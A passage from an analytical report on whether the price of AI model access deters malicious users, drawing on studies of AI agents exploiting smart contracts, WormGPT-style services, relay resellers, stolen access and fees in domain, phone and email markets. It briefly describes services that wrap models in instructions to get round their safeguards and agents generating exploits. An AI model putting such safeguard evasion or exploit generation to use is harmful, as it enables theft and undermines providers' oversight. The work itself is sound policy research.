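The takings are also uneven. Xiao and colleagues separately tested agents on contracts that real thieves had robbed after the models' training data ended. The agents took up to $4.6 million in simulation, and two flaws accounted for 92% of it. One of them yielded $3.5 million to the most successful model, enough to pay for 2.9 million searches at $1.22 each. How much a thief would pay for access depends mainly on his chance of finding a flaw that valuable, and a sample with two small successes is not enough to estimate that chance.

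A real thief may also collect less than the simulated amount, because someone else may get to the money first. Four days after the agents discovered one of the two new flaws, a real attacker independently exploited it and took about $1,000. A well-meaning hacker rescued the funds exposed by the other flaw.

*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) reports much worse results for attackers. Five AI agents each had six hours to attack the contracts in 22 real incidents, and none of the 110 attempts made a profit, although the best agent had scored 61% on a set of selected tasks. That was in March 2026, and models have improved since. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that criminals had planned a mass attack using a previously unknown software flaw. Google believes they used AI to find the flaw and write an exploit for it. Google may have stopped them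 before they used it, so nobody knows what the attack would have earned.

*AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) offers the most useful comparison between honest and malicious buyers. It assumes that one contract in a thousand has a flaw. At that rate, an attacker who searches contracts breaks even when a successful theft is worth $6,000, but a defender breaks even only at $60,000. This implies that a defender earns about a tenth of what an attacker could take. If a flawed contract holds $20,000, an attacker can spend up to $20 on each search and a defender only $2. Any price per search between those two amounts drives away the defender and keeps the attacker, as in the keen case.

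An owner who checks his own contract for flaws may value the search as much as a thief does, because he could lose everything the thief would gain. A price is therefore most likely to drive away people who look for flaws in other people's software, often for little or no reward.

Flaws in widely used products are worth far more. In 2024 Crowdfense, which buys and resells unpublished flaws, mostly for government use, advertised prices of $5 million to $7 million for a complete, working way to break into an iPhone. These aren't records of sales, and the prices would presumably fall if AI made such flaws easy to find. Still, $5 million would buy 125 billion output tokens on Fable 5.2. Somebody with a reasonable chance of finding such a flaw wouldn't be put off by a model that cost ten times as much.

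### What criminals already pay for AI

Some criminals buy AI tools made for them. *Malla* (Lin et al., 2024) examines 212 AI services built for malicious use, many of which ran on ordinary models with instructions designed to get round their safeguards. The best known, WormGPT, cost about 100 euros a month in 2023, and *Malla* estimates that it took in around $28,000 in two months. That is about 260 monthly payments, or some 130 customers if everyone subscribed for both months. *The Dual-Use Dilemma of AI*, by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, reports that by November 2025 a successor, WormGPT 4, was on sale for $50 a month or $220 for permanent access.

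These buyers pay about as much as honest customers, who spend $20 to $200 a month on much better models, because they want a model that doesn't refuse. Each purchase shows only that the buyer valued the tool at its price or more, and provides no information about criminals who decided not to buy. The lower price in 2025 may reflect competition from free tools rather than a fall in what criminals would pay. Even so, people who pay $50 a month for WormGPT 4 would presumably pay $20 a month for a leading model if they could get it to fulfill their requests.

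Criminals also want the expensive tiers. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes attackers who seek anonymous access to premium models, using free trials and a succession of new accounts to get past usage limits. The list price won't deter them as long as they can get the premium tier through a trial or from a discount reseller.

### One price for every use

Here are honest and malicious buyers side by side, for the kinds of misuse where the evidence allows a comparison:

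| Use | What it is worth to a malicious buyer | What it is worth to an honest buyer, or what he pays | Who would pay more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a million bulk emails | About $4 | About $800 for delivery | Honest |
| Writing one targeted email | $0.34 to $5.68 | The same, if he earns as much per sale and gets as many replies | Neither |
| Searching a contract that holds $20,000 if flawed | $20 | $2 for an outside defender, up to $20 for the owner | Malicious, or neither |
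| A month's subscription | At least $50 for WormGPT 4's buyers | $20 to $200 for a mainstream model | Unclear |

If providers sold these uses separately, they could price bulk email to deter spammers without driving away honest senders. But a token costs the same whatever it is used for. A price high enough to deter someone robbing contracts would also drive away most people who write emails for a living, while a lower price would deter only spammers. The estimates also suggest that selection is positive for the most damaging misuse. The misuse that a small charge would stop earns fractions of a cent per message, while thefts that do thousands or millions of dollars of damage at once can support a much higher price.

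### Extreme aims and small budgets

These figures all concern people who want money. Someone who wants to kill people may value a model's help more than any thief does, but he can't pay more than he can raise. Oftedal (2015), in *The Financing of Jihadi Terrorist Cells in Europe*, studied 40 cells that plotted attacks in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, and estimated that three quarters of the plots cost less than $10,000. Members often paid for the plots from their own wages and savings.

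Those figures estimate what the plots cost, but a cell that spent $5,000 might have been able to raise $20,000 if necessary. They also describe attacks with knives, guns and homemade bombs. Not all such groups are poor. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had built its own chemical plant. States that sponsor attacks can pay any price a provider might plausibly charge.

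Economists treat ability to pay as a hidden trait, separate from how much a buyer values the item. *Standard Auctions with Financially Constrained Bidders* (Che and Gale, 1998) studies bidders who privately know both how much they value the item and how much they can spend. A buyer purchases only if the price is below both amounts. Suppose ten extremists each value access to a model at $1 million, but their budgets are spread evenly from $0 to $10,000. A price of $10,000 excludes all of them, even though each values access at far more.

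The same price also excludes honest people with small budgets. Suppose 1,000 researchers each value access at 50,000, but half have large grants and half have budgets like the extremists'. At a price of 10,000, the 500 poorer researchers can't buy, and society loses 25 million of value. The price is worthwhile only if each extremist would otherwise do more than 2.5 million of harm. The price rises in the earlier examples lost little value because the honest buyers who left were the ones who valued access least, whereas a budget limit excludes people who may have as much to gain as those who stay.

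For an attack that could kill many people, 2.5 million is a low threshold, so a high price might be justified if nothing better were available. Che and Gale show in *The Optimal Mechanism for Selling to a Budget-Constrained Buyer* (2000) that a seller may earn more by offering buyers with little cash a cheaper option that gives them only a chance of getting the item. But if the seller offered such an option for poor researchers, an extremist with the same budget could take it too, which would defeat the purpose of the high price unless the seller checked who was asking.

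Per-token pricing does little to keep out a malicious buyer with a small budget, because he can buy fewer tokens. On Fable 5.2, $10,000 buys 250 million output tokens, about as much text as 100,000 web pages. Someone who needs help with a few difficult steps would use a small fraction of that. To keep such a buyer out, the provider would have to set a large minimum purchase.

Honest research can cost much more than most of these plots did. Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) that one researcher working with its Mythos Preview model had found an attack on HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, and HAWK's designers withdrew the proposal the next day. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 of model use, which few academics could have afforded personally. A provider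 that looked for misuse among its biggest spenders would have investigated that researcher long before anyone running the contract search, which cost $3,476.

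## Observed AI markets: resale, stolen access and free alternatives

The list price deters criminals only if they have to pay it. They may be able to avoid it by spreading their use over several accounts, buying from an unauthorised reseller, using stolen access, or running a model that anyone can download.

### Splitting one customer across several accounts

AI companies set prices and limits per account, and one person can have several accounts. Suppose a provider tries to discourage heavy use by charging $3 for the first million tokens on an account each month and $15 for each further million. A customer who needs ten million tokens a month pays $138 on one account. If he splits them evenly over ten accounts, he pays $3 on each, or $30 in total. The table adds the price of the extra accounts.

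| Accounts used | Extra accounts free | Extra accounts $1 each | $12 each | $20 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $138 | $138 | $138 | $138 |
| 2 | $126 | $127 | $138 | $146 |
| 5 | $90 | $94 | $138 | $170 |
| 10 | $30 | $39 | $138 | $210 |

Each extra account saves him $12, the difference between the two prices, so splitting pays whenever an extra account costs less than that. More generally, if *T*(*q*) is the price of *q* tokens on one account and an extra account costs *a*, two accounts are cheaper than one when

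*T*(*q*) − 2*T*(*q*/2) > *a*

The cost of an extra account limits how steeply prices can rise with use. If extra accounts cost $2, the provider in this example can't charge more than $5 for each further million without giving heavy users a reason to split their use across accounts.

The three-step surcharge worked out earlier for light, medium and heavy users has the same weakness. A customer who uses 60 million tokens a month would pay $62.50 in surcharges on one account but $30 on four, because each account's use would fall in the lowest step. If accounts are cheap, heavy users would split their use this way, and the surcharge would in effect be a uniform $0.50 per million tokens. The provider would do better to charge everyone the best uniform surcharge, $1.00 per million.

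Usage ceilings fail in the same way unless the provider ties accounts to identities. Under the monthly ceiling of 45 million tokens from the same example, each heavy user loses $112.50 of value, so he would pay up to that much for a second account.

Splitting usage across accounts can also make a surcharge exclude honest customers but not malicious ones. Suppose an honest and a malicious customer both value ten million tokens at $100. The honest one works for a company that keeps to the provider's terms, so he would have to pay $138 and doesn't buy. The malicious one gets nine extra accounts at $1 each and pays $39.

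### Pooling many customers into one account

A fixed fee on each account discourages customers from splitting their usage, because they have to pay the fee again for each new account. But it encourages customers to share an account, as does any volume discount. In Bergemann and colleagues' example, the heaviest buyer paid 6.583 for 47 tokens, while a light buyer paid 0.208 for half a token. A reseller that bought the heaviest buyer's tier could supply 94 light buyers. If it charged each of them 0.15, it would take in 14.10, more than twice what it paid. The provider would make a profit of 0.71 from the reseller, compared with 13.71 from selling to the 94 buyers directly.

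If customers can easily split and pool their usage, they can get around any price schedule except a constant price per token with no fee. Anthropic's published API prices have that form, and the threat of resale may be one reason. The provider can still choose that price, but it can't screen customers by how much they use.

Providers also give away some tokens or sell them on other terms, and resellers can exploit the differences. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes a reseller that advertises unlimited tokens at a discount and attributes its low prices to startup credits. Google offers AI startups up to $350,000 in credits and Anthropic up to $100,000. According to Okta, criminals pool credits from many fraudulent accounts and send their customers' requests through them. Free credits are an extreme case of a price that rises with use, because the first tokens are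 free and later ones cost the full amount, so someone who can keep opening new accounts never has to pay.

### The relay market

A relay is an unauthorised reseller that forwards customers' requests to an AI provider through accounts it controls. Many relays serve customers in China, where Anthropic and OpenAI don't sell access. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) reports that resellers there advertise openly, take payment in yuan and use accounts registered abroad. In The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, an occupant of an ordinary Beijing office building said that six of its roughly 30 tenants were in this business.

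The largest count comes from Team Cymru, an internet security company. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the company's researchers confirmed 10,867 relay servers in eight days of scanning data, and that the number later passed 80,000. The first 10,867 were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company hosted more than about 11% of them, so no single company could shut the market down. These figures count servers, not businesses or customers. In one cluster in the United States, just over 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 relays, or about 13 addresses per relay. Okta found one relay with nearly 900 active users.

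*An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) divides the trade into four layers. Suppliers sell accounts, pools combine dozens or hundreds of accounts into one connection, relays sell that connection to the public, and developers and companies buy it. Many operators run both a pool and a relay. The market is mature enough to have price-comparison sites and affiliate programmes.

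Lenhard's firm, the security startup Vectoral, tracks 49 relays. At the ten cheapest, the median discount from the official price ranged from 94.1% to 97.8%. Lenhard also cites a package that offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $60. Each dollar therefore bought about $56 of usage, a discount of 98%. But he describes the package as giving $0.13 of usage per dollar spent, which would make the relay almost eight times as expensive as Anthropic. The 0.13 is probably the price in yuan of one dollar of credit.

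A security company has a commercial reason to emphasise fraud, but other sources also report deep discounts. *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓* (안, 2026), a ZDNet Korea column that draws on The Information's reporting, puts the resale price at 10% of the official one. Some relays charge the official price or more. Researchers at Queen's University in Canada included ten of these among the 20 English-language relays they chose to test.

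Xiao and colleagues' search of smart contracts cost $3,476 and found $3,694 to steal. Through a relay that sells access at 95% off, the same search would cost about $174. Even if the relay always charged 5% of the list price, the provider would have to raise that price to more than 21 times its current level before the search lost money.

### What relay customers receive

Relays can't offer discounts like these by reselling tokens bought at list price. Some get their tokens free or below list price, and some may deliver a cheaper model than the one they advertise.

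Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Real Money, Fake Models*. They call relays "shadow APIs" and found 17 of them by searching the published code of research papers. They tested eight models at each of three popular services with a fingerprinting method that sends chosen questions and compares the answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 combinations failed, and three more differed substantially from the official model. On one set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through the official API and about 37% through each of the three relays.

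Zhang and colleagues note that a fingerprint matching another model is evidence of a substitution but not proof. They also chose the three services partly for their popularity, so the failure rate may differ at other services.

*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues at Queen's University, 2026) examined whether cheap relays are worse. It tested 20 relays that offered OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 or both, using questions that the official model answered correctly and several cheaper models missed. Seven of the ten relays that undercut the official price gave significantly different results from the official model, compared with two of the ten that didn't. If price made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

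Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of relay and model. Seven matched the official model in one test but not the other, so a customer who tests a relay once can't count on getting the same service later. Altered instructions or settings could also explain some of the differences. The sample excluded relays that lack an English interface or only take cryptocurrency, so it probably missed many of the cheapest ones.

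Five of the 20 relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for the same request. Wu and colleagues could check account balances at six relays, and all six charged for exactly the usage they reported, including one that reported extra tokens. Charging for extra tokens can wipe out a relay's discount. On Opus 5.5, a request with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens officially costs 1.4 cents. A relay that charges half price but adds 4,200 input tokens would bill 1.54 cents.

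Model substitution can have a larger effect. If a relay advertises Fable 5.2 at 95% off, customers pay $2 per million output tokens. If it actually supplies Haiku 5.5, which officially costs $0.50, they are paying four times that model's official price.

Part of the reported discount is therefore illusory, and the risk of getting the wrong model makes relays less attractive to malicious buyers too. Relays can also read everything their customers send, which may worry someone planning a crime. But criminals can often see whether the model does what they need, and try another relay if it doesn't. They might even prefer a substitute, since Zhang and colleagues found that answers from some relays scored nearly twice as high for harmfulness as the official model's, while others scored lower.

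### Ordinary customers and hidden ones

Most relay customers appear to be honest users who want cheap tokens or live where the models aren't on sale. Lenhard lists individual developers, small startups and software companies as customers. Researchers use relays too. Zhang and colleagues looked at 92 projects that used language-model APIs in papers from two leading 2024 conferences, and found that 21 had used at least one relay. The size of the market shows how easily customers can avoid official prices, but it can't be used to estimate misuse because nobody has measured how many relay customers are malicious.

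A malicious customer can hide among a relay's honest ones because the provider sees only the relay's accounts, so penalties fall on the relay instead of the customer. Suppose one fraudster causes a provider to close three of a relay's accounts each month, and each costs $20 to replace. The relay loses $60 a month, or about 7 cents for each of 900 customers. The fraudster loses nothing unless the relay identifies and drops him. The relay may be able to identify him, since Markovic reports that the latest version of the most common relay software can bill each user separately and audit their prompts. It is unknown whether relay operators look for misuse.

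### Copying a model through relays

Some larger customers buy access in order to copy the model through distillation, which means sending it many questions and training a cheaper model on the answers. Major providers prohibit using their models' outputs to train competing models. In September 2026, three American security agencies warned that AI companies in China were doing this on a large scale.

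Outside observers can't easily tell how much relay traffic is distillation. Team Cymru found 17 relays that sent requests directly to Anthropic's API, uploading about 81 gigabytes and downloading about 1.4. The imbalance could come from large-scale automated querying, but the researchers couldn't read the requests and didn't confirm any distillation. An ordinary coding assistant that sends a long file with each request would also upload far more than it downloads, and someone collecting answers to train on would want a lot of output.

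Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) looks at payments to relays. Of 100 relays surveyed, 40 accepted cryptocurrency, so Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, could follow some of the money. Payments from wallets with suspected links to China rose above normal in the days after new American models came out. The buyers could have included companies that copy models and people who wanted to try the new ones, and Chainalysis says its data can't confirm the cause.

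Distillation takes a lot of tokens, so a price per token affects a company distilling a model more than someone who needs help with one dangerous step. Ten billion output tokens from Fable 5.2 cost $400,000 at list price and $20,000 through a relay at 95% off. Even the list price may be small compared with the cost of developing the same capabilities independently. A usage cap looks better suited to distillation, because the heaviest users do the harm, but a company that buys through hundreds of pooled accounts may stay under the cap on each one. The greater obstacle may be the quality of what the relay supplies, since a company that is unknowingly sold a substitute trains its own model on the substitute's answers instead of Fable's.

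### Stolen access

Criminals who use stolen access pay the provider nothing. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2 November 2026) describes criminals who break into companies' cloud accounts and use AI models at the victims' expense. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Google found charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million before the victims cut off access. Some groups specialise in breaking in and others in reselling the access.

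*Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) describes a reseller that offers unlimited use of what it says are the most advanced models for about $60 a month. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google believes the reseller can profit at $60 a month only by using stolen access. One of the reseller's suppliers made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million, about $2 per request. The reseller would need more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to pay that bill.

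Raising the official price increases the victim's bill and makes stolen access easier to sell, but it doesn't cost the thief any more. If the price of a legitimate subscription doubled to between $200 and $500, more people would be tempted by the reseller's $60 unlimited plan, or the reseller could charge more for it. The thief also has no reason to choose a cheaper tier. If he uses the access himself, he gives up what he could have sold it for, but that won't be much more than $60, because buyers can already get unlimited use at that price.

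Spending limits work better than prices against stolen access. A company that caps its use at $5,000 a day can't lose $100,000 in a day, whoever is using its account. An honest customer has a reason to want such a cap, and a thief can't get around it by opening more accounts, because he is using the victim's. Identity checks at sign-up help less, since the victim is a real company that would pass them. The provider or the victim has to notice that the account's behaviour has changed. This seems to happen, since the $60 service has announced several outages, probably when victims discovered the theft and revoked access.

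A provider has less incentive to look for theft if it makes the victim pay the bill, because the thief's use then counts as revenue. If it waives the bill, it bears the cost of the computing.

### Models that anyone can download

A malicious user can also avoid providers by running an open-weight model. He still has to pay for computing, but no company can charge him for access, limit his use or close his account. He can also retrain the model to refuse fewer requests.

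The best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. For cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, after that estimate, so the cybersecurity gap may have narrowed since.

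These alternatives limit how much harm a price can prevent. If a fraudster makes $500 a month with a leading model and could make $450 with an open-weight one after paying for computing, charging him $51 a month for the leading model would make him switch but prevent at most a tenth of his fraud.

When the open-weight model can't do the job at all, a price can prevent more harm, but only until open-weight models catch up. If a new capability lets criminals do $1 million of harm a month, a price that kept them all out would prevent about $3 million of harm with a three-month gap, or $6 million to $7 million with Epoch AI's gap of six to seven months. A shorter gap reduces the harm prevented, but it also shortens the time that honest customers who couldn't afford the leading model would wait for an open-weight equivalent.

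The gap may be shorter still for malicious users, because the leading models refuse many of their requests. For people like WormGPT's customers, an older open-weight model that complies may be more useful than the newest closed one. Benchmark scores also average over many tasks, so a model that is three months behind on average may be further behind, or not behind at all, on the task a criminal needs.

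A few months can still matter if defenders use them to find and fix flaws before criminals get an equally capable model. Those fixes continue to prevent harm after criminals catch up. But a high price is a poor way to give defenders that time if it excludes outside defenders before it excludes thieves, as in Gervais and Zhou's comparison.

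## Field evidence from other online markets: fees and abuse

None of the AI studies described so far changed the price of access and measured whether misuse rose or fell. The nearest test comes from older online markets, where honest customers and criminals have faced the same fees for years. Phishers buy web addresses, scammers buy fake accounts and spammers send email. If abusers value these things less than honest customers do, a fee should remove a larger share of the abuse than of the honest use.

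### What draws phishers to a seller of web addresses

Phishers build fake websites to steal passwords and card numbers, and each site needs an address, or domain name. Companies called registrars sell domain names by the year, at prices that depend on the ending (.com, .top, .shop). Browsers and email services soon block a malicious domain, so phishers keep buying new ones.

In *INFERMAL*, Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues (2025) studied what attracts these buyers, with funding from ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates domain names. They collected 14,474 domains that phishers had registered and used between August 2023 and January 2024, along with each registrar's prices, free extras and checks on customers. Their first model estimates how many malicious domains each combination of registrar and domain ending attracts. Their second compares the malicious domains with about 15,400 legitimate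 ones from the same period to estimate what makes a new domain more likely to be malicious.

| Feature of the offer | Number of malicious domains | Odds that a domain is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Price lower by $1 | +6.6% | No clear difference |
| Discount larger by $1 | +49% | +1.3% |
| Free web hosting | +88% | No clear difference |
| Automated registration through an API | +401% | No clear difference |
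| Checks on email address or phone number | −70% | No clear difference |
| Restrictions on who may register | −63% | −19% |
| Free security certificate | −81% | No clear difference |

The 49% figure applies only to discounts, although the abstract of *INFERMAL* applies it to any reduction in fees. Discounts may matter more than ordinary prices because they are temporary and easy to spot. Dave Piscitello, who studies domain abuse, told KrebsOnSecurity (2023) that phishers look for whichever domain ending is on promotion, buy hundreds or thousands of domains, and then move on.

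The first model doesn't adjust for how many domains each registrar sells. A discount that brings in more customers of every kind will also bring in more phishers, so the second model is the better test of screening. Its results look close to the matched case, in which a price removes the same share of honest and malicious buyers. If a dollar of discount raises the number of malicious domains by 49% but the odds that a domain is malicious by only 1.3%, the number of honest domains must rise by about 47%. If 10% of new domains are malicious, ending a $10 discount would lower that share to about 8.9%.

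The same arithmetic suggests that restrictions, such as requiring a local address or membership of a profession, may also deter honest customers. Restrictions are associated with 63% fewer malicious domains but only 19% lower odds that a domain is malicious rather than honest, which implies about 54% fewer honest domains. ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025), however, reports that restrictions did not appear to deter legitimate customers. The 54% estimate is rough, because the second model allows for unexplained differences between registrars and the first doesn't. Still, restrictions were the only feature besides discounts that clearly separated malicious domains from honest ones, and their effect was larger than that of a $10 discount.

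Some of the estimates can't be causal. It is hard to see why a free security certificate would repel phishers. Nosyk and colleagues also expected phishers to favour registrars that let customers look up many names at once, but in their first model, a tool that handles 5,000 names is associated with 78% fewer malicious domains. Registrars that offer these extras probably differ in ways the researchers didn't measure. Only 254 of the malicious domains came with free web hosting, so the estimate for hosting is based on little data. In a later summary for the Internet Society's *Exposing the Roots of Phishing DNS Abuse*, Nosyk reports that hosting does attract phishers disproportionately.

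According to ICANN, phishers' domains cost $4.71 on average, compared with $8.62 for legitimate ones, and nearly half cost $2 or less. But these prices don't measure the most phishers would have paid. Some paid over $50 for a name that suited the fraud, such as usps.bar, which imitates the US Postal Service and cost $69. At the $136 per successful fraud assumed in the spear-phishing experiment, one success would pay for 28 domains at the average price. Phishers may look for bargains simply because one cheap domain works as well as another.

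Losing a domain doesn't deter phishers much either. Registrars suspended the phishing domains an average of about an hour after they appeared on a blocklist, and registrars that acted faster attracted about as many phishers as slower ones. Losing a $2 domain is in effect forfeiting a $2 deposit, which is far too small to deter a phisher if an hour of activity brings in even one victim.

### Abuse that moves to another seller

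*INFERMAL* compares registrars over a single period, so it can't show whether a discount creates new phishing or draws it from a rival registrar. Two price changes suggest that much of the phishing moves from one registrar to another.

During 2007 and 2008, a Chinese .cn domain cost one yuan, about 12 to 15 cents, and spammers bought them in large numbers. In December 2009 the .cn registry began to require paper documents and restricted registration by individuals. The lowest price rose to 69 yuan, about $10. In *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention*, Liu, Levchenko and colleagues tracked the domains that appeared in spam before and after the change. Spammers stopped registering .cn domains almost immediately, and by mid-January they were registering as many Russian .ru domains as they had .cn domains. They kept using their stock of old .cn domains for about six weeks, then switched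 to .ru within a week. The total volume of spam did not change.

We can't separate the effect of the price from that of the paperwork in this case, because both changes came at the same time. Part of the fall in registrations also came before the announcement, perhaps because some spammers had heard about it in advance. Neither measure made spam unprofitable while .ru domains remained available.

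The second change removed a free supplier. Freenom gave away domains under five national endings until early 2023. Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2024* (2024), by a consultancy that tracks domain abuse, allows a comparison of the year to April 2023, most of which came before Freenom closed, with the year after:

| | Year to April 2023 | Year to April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing attacks | 1,850,392 | 1,897,952 |
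| Domains registered by phishers | 725,520 | 878,111 |
| Attacks using a subdomain service | 302,086 | 454,948 |

Phishers who had relied on Freenom could still avoid paying by using subdomain services, which let people put a website under an address the service already owns, usually for free. Attacks through these services rose by half. But phishers also registered 21% more domains, and more of these had cheap new endings. Having to pay a dollar or two instead of nothing evidently didn't drive phishers out of the market. Interisle couldn't determine how much phishing would have grown if Freenom had stayed open, so the closure may have prevented some.

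Phishers can choose from more than 2,000 accredited registrars, so one who would pay $100 if he had to can still leave over a difference of $1. A registrar that raises its price by $5 and loses all its phishers may therefore have prevented no phishing, if they simply moved to another registrar. Similarly, an AI provider that raises its price may prevent no fraud if its fraudsters switch to a free model.

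A market-wide price rise might have more effect, because phishers need so many domains. Interisle (2026) found that 10% of the 85 million domains registered in 2025 under "generic" endings, the ones not tied to a country, were already on blocklists. It estimates that phishers and other criminals bought 88% of the blocklisted domains in bulk. The largest batch was 10,848 .bond domains, registered through the Japanese company GMO in just over five hours. The batch would have cost about $8,100 at the 75 cents per domain GMO was charging, and about $108,000 at $10 per domain. An honest business that needs one domain would pay only $9.25 more.

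Sellers have little reason to impose such an increase. Criminals are probably their least profitable customers, because they rarely renew their domains, but Interisle argues that tolerating them can still be profitable if deterring them would cost more or drive away better customers. Volume discounts also favour criminals. Interisle infers that many criminals pay with real money, because registrars cancel few domains while they can still get refunds. If so, higher prices would cost criminals at least some money.

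CircleID's *What the Interisle Report Reveals, and What It Doesn’t, About DNS Abuse*, by the head of an industry association, replies that only the registrars' own data can settle how criminals pay. It also points out that blocklists include suspected scams and spam that registrars aren't required to act on. The 10% therefore covers more than the phishing measured in *INFERMAL*.

Identity checks have a mixed record in this market too. According to ICANN, Denmark's .dk and China's .cn both require identity verification, but .dk has little abuse while .cn is among the most abused domain endings.

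### The price of a fake account

Most large platforms are free to join but ask for a phone number and send a code to it. This takes almost no effort for someone who already has a phone, but someone who wants a thousand accounts needs access to a thousand numbers. The requirement therefore burdens abusers more than honest users, unlike a fee that is the same for everyone.

In *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014), researchers bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts from criminal sellers over ten months and, with Google's help, examined a random sample of 300,000 such accounts. In the slides *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues report that sellers charged $5 for a thousand Mail.ru accounts and $8 for a thousand Yahoo accounts, while phone-verified accounts cost 10 to 100 times as much as ordinary ones.

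Criminals then found cheaper numbers. Many used free internet phone services, which could receive the code without a SIM card. The black-market price of a verified Google account fell by 30% to 40%, until Google penalised numbers from the phone companies that criminals used most. Meeting Google's requirement had become cheaper although the requirement hadn't changed, and Google could influence that cost only by deciding which numbers to accept.

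The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks the daily price of a verification code for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries, according to *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that in the year to July 2025, a code cost an average of $4.93 with a Japanese number, $3.24 with an Australian one, 26 cents with an American one and 8 cents with a Russian one. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo identity rules.

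A high price in one country protects a platform only if the abuser needs a phone number from that country. The university describes a network of 1,140 automated accounts on X. At X's worldwide average of 10 cents, verification codes for all of them would cost $114. At the average price for Japanese numbers, the codes would cost about $5,600, but an account on X can discuss Japanese politics with a number from any country. WhatsApp and Telegram show users' phone numbers, so a foreign number can reveal an impostor. Codes for those two services cost about a dollar on average, and in the month before national elections prices rose by 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram.

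The price rises suggest that some buyers wanted the accounts enough to pay more, though the amounts were small. The rises don't show how many buyers gave up. The researchers think expensive SIM cards probably suppress abuse, but the index records prices and the number of codes on offer, not the harm people do with the accounts.

Prices may also reflect how strictly a platform vets accounts. The Jerusalem Post reports that an American phone number for verifying an account cost about $3 for WhatsApp and 8 cents for X, and that Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the research, thought WhatsApp's stricter vetting might explain the gap. Sellers also differ in how often their codes work. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large seller's codes worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. The more reliable codes came from physical SIM cards, which platforms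 find hard to distinguish from those of ordinary customers.

At these prices, a phone check adds little to the cost of opening a second account with an AI provider. The customer in the earlier example, who split his tokens over several accounts, saved $12 a month with each extra account, so paying 26 cents for a code wouldn't stop him.

### Charging for email

Spam should be the easiest abuse to deter with a price, since one spammer earned only about $4 per million messages. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992), Dwork and Naor proposed requiring computing time from senders instead of money. Before sending each message, the sender's computer would have to solve a puzzle that took some computation to solve but almost none to check. Someone who sent a few messages a day wouldn't notice, but a spammer would need a great deal of computing power.

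Suppose the puzzle takes one minute and an hour of computing costs one cent. A million messages would then cost about $167, roughly 40 times what the spammer earned from them. He would have to stop if he paid for the computing himself.

But spammers often use other people's computers. At one minute per message, a computer can send 1,440 messages a day. The Storm pharmacy campaign sent about 13.5 million a day, which would take some 9,300 hijacked computers. A charity with one computer would need a week to send a newsletter to 10,000 members.

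In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard a puzzle a computer would have to solve before sending each email in order to deter spam. They estimated the difficulty needed to make spam unprofitable and the difficulty needed to limit a spammer with stolen computing power, and the two estimates were similar. Records from a large internet provider showed that many honest customers sent too much email to keep up with puzzles that hard, so Laurie and Clayton concluded that the scheme wouldn't work.

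Debin Liu and Jean Camp replied in *Proof of Work can Work* (2006) that senders with a good record could get an easy puzzle, while unknown senders and those with a bad record got a hard one. This answers the objection about honest bulk senders, but the sorting then depends on the sender's record. A spammer who hijacks a computer with a good record gets the easy puzzle too.

Email systems never widely required senders to spend computing time to send a message, so the dispute over this requirement rests on calculations. Like a list price for AI, the requirement deters only people who can't avoid it.

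### Paid badges and developer accounts

In November 2022 Twitter, now called X, began selling its blue tick for $8 a month. Until then the tick had meant that Twitter had checked who was behind an account. Elon Musk, who had just bought the company, said that charging was the only way to defeat bots and trolls.

Within days, impostors had bought ticks for accounts in the names of well-known people and companies. One posed as the drug maker Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was free. Twitter stopped selling ticks. When it resumed in December, it required a phone number and reviewed accounts before giving them the tick.

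The fee did make it expensive to buy ticks in bulk. One for each of the 1,140 automated accounts would cost about $9,100 a month. But an impostor needs only one, and $8 is little to pay to look like a large company. The tick was also worth more to an impostor than to most honest buyers (the keen case), because users still believed that it proved identity. Twitter made this worse by selling the tick without the identity check that had given it meaning.

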